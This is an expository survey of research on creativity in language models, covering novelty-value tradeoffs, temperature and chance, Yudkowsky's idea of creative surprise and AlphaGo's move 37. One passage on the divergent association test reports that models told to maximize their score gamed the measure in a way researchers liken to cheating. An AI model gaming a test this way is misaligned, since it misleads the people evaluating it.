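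In *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, Varshney and Varshney (2023) conclude that any requirement on a chatbot's output, including that it be safe, rules out some possible works and so leaves less room for creativity. Requiring a work to express an intention has the same effect. They note that people are nevertheless often more creative under constraints. Their explanation is that the theorem concerns the best that any system could achieve, while people also have to find good ideas, and a constraint can make the search easier.

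This result is stronger than Cropley's because it does not define value as the opposite of novelty, but it gives critics of language models less support. It concerns averages, so a single work could still be both excellent and very new. It also applies to any person or machine that combines familiar ideas. In a description of the project, *A Mathematical Theory of Creativity*, the University of Illinois said that Varshney was looking for limits on any system, "whether human, machine, or hybrid", and would also study whether particular systems come close to them. A system at the limit can gain novelty only by giving up quality, but one that falls short of it could improve both.

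### Experiments with language models

In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, including Varshney, looked for the trade-off in language models. In the original experiments, the models had to find paths through an artificial network of 17,576 labelled points, and a path was useful if it met certain requirements. The team tested models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. The trade-off appeared at all three sizes, with the novelty of the paths falling as the requirements became stricter.

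Some of this fall in novelty would occur with any solver. Each extra requirement can only eliminate paths, so the most novel path left is never more novel than the most novel one before. Showing that the models contributed to the fall would require comparing their paths with the most novel ones still available. The models also always took the most likely token, so the experiment did not test them with sampling. Even the largest model was far smaller than a current commercial system.

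In a 2026 revision, the researchers replaced the network with real concepts and tested 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one task, the models had to connect two unrelated things by a chain of true statements. Claude Opus 5 got from radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent". The song is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*, and the painting's swirls depict the Milky Way. An answer counted as useful only if every link was true. Its surprise depended on the distance in meaning between neighbouring links, and its originality depended on how much it differed from other answers to the same question. In two further tasks, the models had to find an analogy between the two things or blend them into a new concept.

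On average, the models produced valid chains 59% of the time, valid analogies 53% of the time and valid blends 43% of the time, and 75 volunteers did worse than nearly every model. Models whose chains were more original also tended to produce valid blends more often, with a correlation of 0.48. Some models therefore did better than others on both originality and usefulness, which would be unexpected if the trade-off between the two were fixed. But this compares different models, so each model might still lose validity when pushed to be more original. The models' inventions also overlapped, with about a fifth of the 2,070 concepts sharing at least two properties with another model's invention for the same question. Other language models judged whether the answers were valid, and even when all three judges of the analogies and blends agreed, they matched human judgment only 75% of the time.

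Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Creative Priming*, where they changed the balance between novelty and value within given models. They trained a small model to write a short "primer" for each request, suggesting how to approach it. A second model, which they left unchanged, then received the primer with the request and wrote an answer. They rewarded the first model when the answers were good, differed from the second model's usual answers and differed from one another.

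Training used only a small open model, but the primers also worked on four commercial ones. With the primers, these models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, and average quality rose by 0.5% to 4.6%. The models had therefore been well short of any limit beyond which more variety must lower quality. However, another model scored the quality, and novelty meant difference from a model's usual answers, so the result does not show that the answers were new to the world or of a professional standard.

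Albalak and colleagues also identified a problem that remains even though Cropley's formula fails. If developers reward a model for a creative answer, that answer becomes more probable, and the model begins to repeat it, so it is no longer new. They call this the creative paradox. In their tests, they counted how many of 64 answers to each request were novel, good and distinct from one another. Two methods that directly rewarded the answering model averaged 16.4 and 7.6, while priming averaged 22.8. More training with one of the direct methods did not close the gap and sometimes made its results worse.

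## The reply that chance can supply creative novelty

Some people accept that creative ideas are improbable but reply that chance can produce them. A program that draws its words at random will sometimes write something nobody would have predicted. Blackwell objects that a random draw is not a message from anyone, so it is only noise. The best answer to him comes from the theory that people also get new ideas by trying things without knowing whether they will work.

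### Blind variation and selective retention

The American psychologist Donald Campbell published the theory in 1960. He proposed that a creative thinker produces many candidate ideas, tests them and keeps the few that pass. Campbell called this blind variation and selective retention, and thought every real gain in knowledge depended on it. In a passage quoted in Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles*, he argued that people cannot use existing knowledge to foresee what lies beyond it, so the search for something new must involve "fumbling in the dark". Most such attempts fail, so the theory also requires a test to pick out the successes and a way of keeping them.

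An idea is "blind" to the extent that its creator does not know beforehand how useful it will be. Blindness is not the same as randomness, although Simonton (2022) admits in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that he equated the two in earlier work. A thief who tries every PIN from 0000 to 9999 in order is searching blindly but not randomly. James Watson's trials were also mostly blind, because he knew that one of four possible arrangements of the bases inside DNA would fit, but not which one.

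Simonton's formula for creativity gives an idea a higher score the less its creator knew in advance about its utility. Simonton plotted 10,000 hypothetical combinations of the formula's three quantities. The combinations with the least foresight included the most creative ideas, along with a great many worthless ones.

Ignorance can even be an advantage. Experts ignore ideas they believe to be useless. No chemist today, for example, would try to explain a reaction with phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning materials released. But this habit also leads experts to dismiss useful ideas that look useless. Someone who is daydreaming, or playing around at a keyboard, doesn't rule ideas out this way. Most of what they come up with is no good, but it can include a useful idea that an expert would have dismissed.

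*Without Miracles* explains what a random jump can add to a careful search. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure a little at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose and most at a high dose. A researcher who changes the dose in small steps and keeps every improvement will settle on the low dose, because each small increase makes the result worse. A random jump might land near the high dose, but the researcher still has to measure the patient's blood pressure to know which dose to keep.

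Selection works much better when each test gives a clue about what to try next. The thief may need 10,000 attempts because the cash machine only accepts or rejects the whole PIN. If it confirmed each correct digit, 40 attempts would be enough. Genetic algorithms also use partial success. They test a batch of candidate solutions, recombine the best ones, make random changes and test again. Simonton counts their success in solving real problems as support for Campbell's theory.

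Gabora (2013) objected to applying the theory to Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next, so the sketches were not a set of rivals he could select from. This is a good objection to a close analogy with natural selection. But an artist whose standards change still chooses what to keep, and chance could have suggested some of the options.

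Cziko thinks Campbell went too far in another respect. A locksmith can press a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks, and the key will fit without trial and error. Backpropagation, the method developers use to train neural networks, is similar because each error indicates how to adjust the network. However, *Without Miracles* distinguishes passing on knowledge from creating it. Copying a program to another computer gives that computer new abilities, but somebody had to develop the program first. A defender of chance can therefore grant that training mostly gives a language model what people already know, and look for novelty in what happens when it generates text.

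### Chance in art

Artists have often used chance on purpose, as Cage did in his compositions. In 1975 Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt made *Oblique Strategies*, a set of cards that each suggest something to try when the usual approach has failed. Blackwell credits the artist in such cases. His own example of Sonic Pi fits Campbell's theory well. It already involved variation and selection, and the change that let musicians repeat a passage they liked added retention.

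Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describes traditions that do not credit the human performer as the creator. Automatic writers, including W. B. Yeats and Arthur Conan Doyle, tried to suppress conscious thought while they wrote. The surrealists hoped to let the subconscious mind write instead. Chinese spirit writing, first recorded in the fifth century, channels deities, and American spiritualists used talking boards to receive messages from their ancestors. Sarkar argues that outsiders should not insist that the performer was the real creator. If communities decide what counts as creative, randomness is not a universal reason to deny that a community could see AI as a source of creativity.

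These examples support the case for creativity in language models less than they seem to, because the practitioners credited a spirit, a deity or the subconscious, not chance. Somebody who came to believe that only trembling muscles moved the pen would probably have stopped reading the results as messages. So the practitioners agreed with Blackwell that creative writing needs a sender but, unlike him, believed there was one. Sarkar's conclusion is also about how a community may regard a text, and a community can be wrong about where a text came from.

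Automatic writing is unusual because its practitioners tried to keep judgment out of it. Most other appeals to chance, from Campbell's theory to genetic algorithms, require something to select among the variations. Drawing tokens at random varies a language model's output, but it does not by itself test the finished text.

### How temperature works

A language model's draws are not completely blind, because the model usually gives nonsense a low probability. Temperature controls how closely the draw follows the model's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

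new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At T = 2, the program takes their square roots, which are about 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32, and divides each by their total of 1.60 to get 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At T = 0.5, it squares the probabilities to get 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and divides each by their total of 0.54 to get 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The last column of the table gives the average surprisal of the token drawn, calculated from the model's original probabilities.

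| Temperature | Likeliest token | Second token | Third token | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.70 bits |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 bits |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.57 bits |

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and at very high temperatures it picks all tokens about equally often.

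Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability. If the model gives an apt metaphor and a spelling mistake the same probability, they stay equally probable at any temperature. So a high temperature reliably makes text more improbable, but that is not enough to make it surprising in an interesting way. Simonton compares two runs of ten random digits, 5446322662 and 9999999999. Each has a surprisal of about 33 bits, but only the second would surprise anyone, because people would suspect that the random number generator was broken. Random drawing nearly always produces runs like the first.

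### Tests of temperature and random words

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested the common belief that temperature is the setting that makes a model creative. They gave Llama 2-Chat, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people then each rated five of 31 stories on five-point scales. The raters compared each story's novelty and typicality with those of the story the model wrote when it always chose the most likely token. They also rated how well each story held together and how hard it was to follow.

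Raising the temperature by 1 increased the novelty rating by about 0.3 points and made the stories about 0.24 points harder to follow. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest therefore changed each of these ratings by only about half a point. Temperature had no significant effect on the other two ratings. Peeperkorn and colleagues also compared 100 stories at each temperature by computer and found that stories generated at higher temperatures largely overlapped in meaning with those generated at lower ones. A higher temperature mainly improved the chance of finding an unusual story in a small sample.

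The experiment used one prompt and a model that is now old. At each step the program also discarded all but the 50 most likely tokens, so even at the highest temperature it could not choose a very unlikely word. More importantly for the appeal to chance, the researchers picked stories at random and measured the average effect. An editor who could read all the stories and publish one would care about the best, which might improve even if the average did not.

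Random words do very well on a test that measures only novelty. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and a computer calculates their score as the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid words. People's scores correlate with their results on other creativity tests. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave the task to a range of language models, collecting 500 answers from each at up to three temperatures. They compared the answers with 500 lists of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database.

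No family of models scored higher than the random lists at any temperature. Most families scored higher when told to maximize their score on the test, which the researchers regard as closer to cheating than to creativity. Increasing the temperature raised the scores of some families and lowered those of others. A person who names seven unrelated words must search their memory and avoid obvious associations. A random draw gets the same result without doing either, so a high score is evidence of creativity in a person but not in a program.

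Nakajima and colleagues then added a cue word to which every answer had to relate. For "unity", one model's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Words drawn without regard to the cue were no longer good answers, and the researchers used them to set the minimum standard of relevance. Smaller model families often did best on the new test, while more advanced ones gave more relevant but less varied words. The researchers suspect that training and post-training cause this shift, but they did not test this. Chance could supply words that were far apart in meaning, but it could not supply their connection to "unity".

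### Unlikely words and new subjects

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, asked where the novelty in a base model's writing comes from when it has no assigned task. One set of experiments used a decoding rule that favoured words far in meaning from the recent text, as long as they were not too improbable. With this rule, the model produced about twice as many four-token sequences that were absent from the training data and copied only a quarter as many passages word for word. But Ono Filho found no detectable improvement in the ideas. Starting from very unusual prompts did not help either.

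In the main experiments, a model received an opening sentence, such as one about a baker whose count of the loaves came out differently each day, and had to continue for 4,500 tokens. Claude Opus 5 scored short passages for surprise from 0 to 10, and Ono Filho averaged the scores over ten openings. Without intervention, the model soon fell into loops, in one case repeating "Highly recommended" for some two thousand tokens, and the average score was 0.45. Discouraging repeated words raised the score to 1.60. Inserting a sentence every 150 tokens to change the subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," raised it to 3.02.

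The new subject caused the improvement, since inserting a paragraph break had no effect. The added sentences did not count towards the scores. However, the program rotated through the same four sentences, and the model often repeated what it had written the last time one of them appeared. Claude was given only the previous 600 tokens, so it could treat a repeated passage as new. With the repeated passages excluded, the subject changes raised the model's score for avoiding repetition by about 1.2 points. Repeating the experiment with ten new openings gave a gain of 0.8 points after the same correction.

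The subject changes came at fixed intervals, regardless of what was happening in the story, so they were blind in Campbell's sense but not random. A critic could fairly object that a person had written them, so the model's new direction came from outside. They also improved only short passages. In every version of the experiment, Claude's average scores for the complete texts were 2.5 out of 10 or lower for surprise, coherence, development and the way later parts took up earlier ones. Ono Filho concluded that the interrupted texts were collections of fragments.

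### Randomness before the first word

Nagarajan and colleagues put the random strings in front of their examples, so chance enters at the start of an answer and the model produces the rest. Besides the joke-like task with parents and children, they designed one in which the model must name three points in a memorized network that are all connected to one another. In two others, the model writes a shuffled list of links that must fit together into a closed loop or a line. The researchers compare this to writing a puzzle or a story whose conflict must be possible to resolve. In each task, whether an answer is valid depends on all its parts, so it helps to plan before writing the first symbol.

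Next-token training makes such plans hard to learn. In the family task, the model is given the two correct children during training before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up the parent they share without learning to choose one in advance. It then has to learn which children can follow which, one pair at a time. With 10 parents who have 100 children each, there are 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model that picked the parent first would need to learn only the 1,000 links between parents and children.

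Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters. Training it to predict several tokens together gave scores nearly five times as high as next-token training on the two tasks that used a memorized network. Most of the next-token model's failures were copies of training examples. The researchers expect the gap to shrink with more training data.

Temperature sampling makes a separate random choice at each token, so it does not supply the missing plan. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a random string at the start worked much better than sampling at the output alone, which kept producing the same few answers. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that without the string, a model has to keep many plans open and work out what each requires next. A random string may fix one plan at the start, so that the model only has to carry it out. A person writing the joke about spies could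 do the same by picking "sneakers" at random from a list of words and then working out the question.

The researchers do not know why a meaningless string can do this. A model that had learned the right probabilities would not need one. Using the strings requires special training, and the researchers tried them only on artificial tasks. In some tests with a smaller model, the advantage depended on a setting that discarded all but the 50 most likely tokens.

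### Chance with and without selection

Chance without selection is a weak answer to the argument from improbability. It makes the output less predictable, so a model is not limited to the most probable text. But when readers compared randomly chosen stories, they found those generated at a higher temperature only slightly more novel, and a decoding rule that favoured unlikely words did not produce better ideas. Chance contributed more when it affected the plan of an answer, though the model still had to turn that plan into something valid.

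The benefit of selection depends on how good the selector is. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's stories is excellent. A single story will probably not be excellent, but 500 stories have a more than 99% chance of including at least one that is. A perfect judge would find it. A judge who recognizes every excellent story but also accepts 5% of the others would keep about 30 stories, only about 5 of them excellent.

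Now suppose a higher temperature makes the stories stranger and reduces the share of excellent ones to one in a thousand. The perfect judge can make up for this by reading 5,000 stories. The other judge would accept about 255 of them, of which only 5 would be excellent. Extra noise means more reading for a reliable selector, but it can make almost all of an unreliable selector's choices wrong.

Ono Filho tried selection in two ways, one of them in the story experiments. Before each change of subject, Claude read the latest passage and let the model carry on if the passage was surprising and coherent. Claude did so 40 times out of 300, but the resulting texts were no better than those interrupted on a fixed schedule. Claude could let a promising passage continue, but the program never produced several continuations and chose the best one.

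In the other experiment, the model had to write rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, and a program measured exactly how well each rule worked. Suggesting a new approach every 300 tokens increased the number of different working rules per run from 1.8 to 5.1, but the best rule was no better. Clearing the earlier text at each suggestion produced slightly better rules, although they rarely beat a standard method. The model never received the measurements, so it could not build on its best attempts as a genetic algorithm does. The experiment therefore tested the effect of producing many variations without the cumulative selection that makes them most useful.

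Selection is also a reply to Blackwell's charge that random text carries no message. If a program composes a thousand random melodies and a listener keeps one, the choice carries about 10 bits of information about what the listener likes, even though every note was random. Blackwell can credit the listener, as he credits Cage. It is harder to find a person to credit when software does the selecting, as when a proof checker accepts one of a model's many attempts at a theorem. The checker's designer may have had no idea which proof would pass.

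## The reply that surprise depends on whose expectations are used

People who appeal to chance accept that a creative text must be improbable for the model that writes it. Others reject this, because an idea can seem unlikely to its audience and still be likely for a system that understands the problem. In the detective story, the reader did not expect the murderer's name, but the predictor gave it a high probability. Those who give this reply think the same can be true of creative ideas in general.

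### Good ideas that people look for last

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, said that creative surprise comes from an idea that is high in a person's preference ordering and low in their search ordering. The preference ordering ranks ideas by how good the person would think they were on seeing them. The search ordering is the order in which the person would think of them.

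Yudkowsky's main example is the internal combustion engine. Before anyone had built one, an engineer listing possible vehicles would have started with horses and considered burning fuel very late, because fire normally destroys a carriage. If the engineer was 99.99% sure that a good vehicle is not on fire, an exception would have a surprisal of about 13 bits. But after seeing the car drive off, the engineer would rank it near the top of the list of good vehicles. If somebody had instead poured petrol over a carriage and lit it, the carriage would have exploded, which would not have surprised or impressed any engineer.

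Any particular run of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million and a surprisal of 20 bits, which is higher than the engine's. But nobody prefers one run to another, so no run ranks high in anyone's preferences. Yudkowsky concludes that creative work must be good by some standard, even if it breaks every other rule. An inventor can replace the horses with an engine, or the whole journey with a video call, as long as the substitute serves the original purpose.

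People search for solutions in different orders. An engineer who understood combustion perfectly might have thought of the engine first and seen nothing creative in it, even though it astonished everybody else. Likewise, a language model's most probable answer could surprise people if the model had learned enough about the problem.

Simonton's formula leads to a different conclusion about the engineer. In the formula, p is the idea's initial probability for the person who has it, so an idea that was obvious to its creator scores close to zero, however much it surprises others. The reply therefore works only if the relevant surprise is the audience's. Blackwell cannot object to that, because he measures information by what the receiver already knows.

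Surprising an audience is still not enough for creativity. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines estimating as best he can how likely the world chess champion Garry Kasparov is to make each possible move in any position. A computer then picks its moves at random according to those estimates. Yudkowsky, a weak player, would be exactly as unsure of the computer's next move as of Kasparov's, yet he would expect to beat the computer easily and lose to Kasparov. When Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, there is usually a reason for it that Yudkowsky missed, whereas the computer has usually blundered. The two moves have the same surprisal for Yudkowsky, who can tell them apart only by knowing something about the player or by waiting to see who wins.

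### Calibrated surprise

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, put a similar idea into numbers for fiction. They argue that an excellent choice by a writer is unlikely at first sight but likely once the reader takes every constraint into account, including the characters, the plot, the language and the theme. They measure this with mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

X is the writer's choice and Y stands for the constraints. H(X) is the average surprisal of the choice when the constraints are unknown, and H(X | Y) is the average when they are known. For a single idea x and particular constraints y, the reduction in surprisal is log₂(p(x | y)/p(x)).

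An idea might have a probability of one in a million at first sight and one in four once every constraint is known. Its surprisal then falls from about 20 bits to 2, a gain of about 18 bits. The table compares this idea with some less interesting choices.

| Choice | Probability at first sight | Probability given the constraints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising and fitting | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 | 17.9 bits |
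| Noise | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 bits |
| Cliché | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 0 bits |
| Fitting but predictable | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

No probability can exceed 1, so an idea can never gain more than its initial surprisal. A cliché to which everybody gave a 50% chance could gain at most 1 bit, even if the story made it inevitable. This avoids the main fault in Cropley's formula, which used one probability for both novelty and value.

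Zou and Xu illustrate a high score with a scene from the film *L.A. Confidential*. A detective in a bar insults a woman he believes is a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star, but she is the film star herself. The audience does not expect this, but the film has already shown a prostitution ring that sells such lookalikes, a detective who knows nothing about Hollywood, and a partner who enjoys letting him embarrass himself. Their example of noise is an imagined novel in which two characters play word association until the last page. "Watermelon" is surprising after "Spanish", but nothing in the story makes it more fitting than any other word.

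They go further and claim that a choice that satisfies every constraint must be surprising. If four independent constraints each rule out 80% of the candidates, only 0.16% remain, and they infer that the remaining candidates are rare and so improbable. This doesn't follow, because those few can include the candidate that everyone thought of first. When a polite character receives a present, "Thank you" may satisfy every constraint and still be the most obvious thing to say.

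A high score does not guarantee merit either. If a novelist repeated an earlier page word for word, the copy would score extremely well, because it would be hard to predict on its own but very easy to predict from the preceding text.

To test the measure, Zou and Xu took 20 passages of published fiction, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English. An experienced writer made a duller but still readable version of each. In a passage by Stephen King, for example, a woman feels "a bolt of fright" at the thought of going on stage, while in the duller version she feels "a little bit tired". Zou and Xu then used Qwen1.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to calculate the probability of every token, first for the passage alone and then with the preceding story included. Including the story lowered the surprisal of the originals by an average of 0.689 bits per token, compared with 0.320 bits for the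 duller versions. The original had the larger drop in all 20 pairs.

Without the story, however, the originals were hardly more surprising than the duller versions. They averaged 4.33 bits per token, compared with 4.27 for the duller versions, and in 10 of the 20 pairs the original was less surprising. Most of the difference appeared once the story was included, when the originals averaged 3.64 and the duller versions 3.95. The test therefore supports the idea that good writing fits its context, but provides little evidence about whether it is surprising.

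Even the fit may be partly explained by style, because the same author wrote the original passage and the story before it, while somebody else wrote the duller version. Some of the books may also have been in the model's training data. Zou and Xu acknowledge that the model is only a rough stand-in for their ideal reader, and claim only that the measure can detect this kind of deliberate damage.

### AlphaGo's move 37

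In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. Google estimated from its own data that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move, which gives it about the same surprisal as Yudkowsky's burning vehicle. The estimate was the same for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won.

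AlphaGo shows how one program can contain both of the probabilities that the reply distinguishes. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui a few months earlier. They first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict a strong human player's next move. Like a language model, the network gave a probability to every possible continuation, and 57% of the time the move it rated most probable was the one the human had played.

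A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted it towards moves that led to wins. The trained copy played 30 million new games against itself. The researchers took one position from each game and trained a separate network, the value network, to predict the winner from that position.

During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead by simulating many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation, it followed the move with the highest value of

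Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move. It combines the value network's estimates with the results of quick, partly random games played to the end. P is the probability that the first network assigned to the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus u makes the search begin with moves that people would probably play, but it shrinks each time the search returns to the same move.

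Suppose the network gives a conventional move a probability of 0.5 and an odd one 0.0001. At first the conventional move's bonus is 5,000 times larger. Once the search has tried the conventional move 4,999 times without trying the odd one, their bonuses are equal. If the odd move then does well in simulations, its Q rises and the search returns to it more often. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

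The Seoul version was newer, but if it chose its moves in the same way, move 37 needed strong support from the search. Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's Q must have been very high to outweigh such a low probability of human play. Without the search, a network that predicted people perfectly would never have played the move if it always chose the most likely option. If it picked moves at random according to their predicted probabilities, it would have played move 37 about once in 10,000 tries, with no sign that it was better than the other unlikely moves.

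Silver and colleagues also found that the network trained on human games guided the search better than a stronger copy trained through self-play. They suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one. Knowledge of how people play was therefore useful to AlphaGo, even though it did not have to choose the moves people would probably make.

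Blackwell found Move 37 surprising but not very creative. He usually attributes a machine's surprises to an easily impressed audience or a random number generator, but neither explains this one. The audience included some of the best players in the world. AlphaGo used random play to help evaluate its options, but it chose the move because the search kept returning to it. His verdict therefore has to rest on his other requirement for creativity, that somebody must want to tell us something.

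Lee drew the opposite conclusion. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said in a statement on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. This is one player's opinion, published by the company that built the program, though he had more reason than most to notice how good the move was. He was right by Yudkowsky's standard, because professionals would have looked at the move late or not at all, and it helped to win the game. Anybody who calls Lee's move 78 creative but not move 37 needs a reason other than probability, because Google estimated the same probability for both.

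Move 37 is weaker evidence about language models. The part of AlphaGo most like a language model is the network that predicted human moves, and that network gave the move a low probability. AlphaGo could find the move because Go has an exact definition of winning, which let the program test moves that people rarely play.

### Learning from inventive people

Another argument for the reply relies on prediction alone. Inventive people do not choose their works arbitrarily, so a model trained on those works may learn the regularities in their choices. Those regularities would also lead to works that nobody has made yet. In the spy-joke task, for instance, a perfect model of the valid answers would produce many that were not in its training sample.

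Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?*, turn this argument into a theorem. They imagine an AI that makes an artwork nobody discovers for 20 years. Meanwhile, a human artist independently makes an identical work and becomes famous for it. They argue that if the artist's work is creative, so is the AI's. They therefore avoid defining creativity and ask whether a model can do what a new human creator would have done.

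In Wang and colleagues' setup, a model receives some information about a creator, such as a poet's upbringing, education and historical period, but not the poet's related poems. It writes a poem, and an evaluator judges whether the poem could pass for that poet's work. They call the model δ-creative if its work passes for a new creator's with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The new creator need not exist, but must come from the same probability distribution as the known ones.

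Nobody can test a model on people who do not exist, so the theorem says how many known creators would be enough. If the model fails for a fraction E of them, and E is less than δ, then the number of creators n must satisfy

n ≥ ln(1/t) / (2(δ − E)²)

where t is the accepted risk of being wrong. For example, a model that fails for 5% of the known creators can be declared 0.1-creative at a risk of 5% if the test includes at least 600 of them. It would then pass for at least nine in ten new creators from the same population. The mathematics is the same as in an opinion poll, where a large enough random sample tells you about people you did not ask.

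A poll of this kind assumes that the model was not trained on work by the creators in the test. If it was, Wang and colleagues add an allowance for overfitting that shrinks as the number of examples grows. They conclude that AI can be as creative as the people it learned from if it can fit enough data about their works and how those works came about. They recommend recording the circumstances and process of creation, and think developers have concentrated too much on collecting finished works.

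The argument depends mostly on that "if", and Wang and colleagues say that they have not shown whether AI can meet the condition. Yudkowsky's chess computer illustrates how hard it might be. Its probabilities could be well calibrated, meaning that Kasparov made the moves it rated at 10% about one time in ten. But someone who knows nothing about chess can also be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37, because exactly one of them will happen. A computer that chooses moves by drawing from its predictions of Kasparov's will play like him only if those predictions separate his good ideas from the many moves he would never make. Likewise, a language model that can only roughly predict what a great poet would write next will produce something unexpected without writing like a great poet.

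Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. This challenges some people's view that a model trained on human writing could never make such predictions because it cannot know more than the writers did. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The author can write "8,633, 89, 97" after one multiplication. A model predicting the primes has to factor the product, which is much harder when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists reporting an experiment only have to write down what happened, but a model predicting their results section would have to foresee it.

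So training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the writers' level, though this does not determine how far a given model will get. Yudkowsky himself says that such models obviously won't learn to factor large numbers this way. Commenters on the essay objected to his claim that the training task is harder than being a human, arguing that people also face tasks they cannot do perfectly. That objection does not refute his more limited point that imitating humans does not restrict a model to human ability.

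### Whether matching past work can lead to something different

A model that matched past work perfectly would sometimes break with tradition, because some people in the past did. Wang and colleagues use nineteenth-century painters as an example of a group a model might match. If one in a thousand of those painters changed how others painted, a perfect model of the group would produce an equally radical painter about once in every thousand attempts. Schoenberg and Lobachevsky are also part of the record a model learns from. The critics are therefore wrong if they think sampling from past work can only give more of what was typical.

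The theorem guarantees much less, because it counts every creator equally. A model could fail for all the radical painters and still be 0.01-creative if it passed for nearly everybody else. The test would probably miss this failure, since a random sample of 600 painters would probably include no radical ones. The creators who matter most to this question are also the ones a model has the fewest examples to learn from.

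The theorem also assumes that new creators come from the same distribution as the old ones, but influential work changes the distribution. Zou and Xu give the example of *The Godfather*, which presented criminals as dignified when audiences expected them to be contemptible. So many later films and books copied it that dignified criminals no longer surprise audiences. A writer who grew up with those works does not come from the same population as one who worked before them. Wang and colleagues define their set of creators to include future ones, but nobody can sample creators who don't exist yet. A researcher with data up to 1900 can check whether a model's paintings pass for those of another painter of that period, but not whether the model would have painted what came next.

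A model might still do this by extrapolating from many past cases. It could learn what people tend to do when the rules of their field stop producing interesting work, then apply that to a field today. Nothing in the mathematics rules this out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work.

AlphaGo got further from human play by pursuing a goal. Its successor AlphaGo Zero began with random moves instead of human games and, Hassabis says, became arguably the strongest player in history. A system that can test its ideas does not need to imitate the people who had the best ones, and mathematics, where a program can check a proof, is an obvious place to look for the same effect in language models. Literature has no agreed equivalent of winning. The commentators who thought move 37 was a mistake learned otherwise during the same game, but readers who dislike a new kind of novel may take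 decades to change their minds, if they ever do. Until then, the novel ranks low in both their preference ordering and their search ordering, so Yudkowsky's account does not count it as a creative surprise for them.

Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, thinks true invention would require an AI to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than find a new strategy within it, as AlphaGo did with move 37. In Boden's terms, move 37 was exploratory, because the rules of Go had always allowed it. But an idea can change what people do without changing the rules. Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later* that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. It could influence them only because people saw its games. The imaginary painting that lay undiscovered for 20 years influenced nobody, although the identical picture made its human painter famous.

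## The view that creativity requires intention, however surprising the result

AlphaGo's move 37 surprised professional players and helped it win the game. Some philosophers and psychologists would accept both facts and still deny that the program was creative, because they think a creator must intend to make something. If they are right, one cannot tell whether a language model is creative from how probable its words were.

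### Lovelace, Turing and surprise

This objection predates electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In Note G, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she did expect it to influence science indirectly, because arranging mathematics to suit the engine would throw new light on many subjects, but the new ideas would belong to the people who did the arranging.

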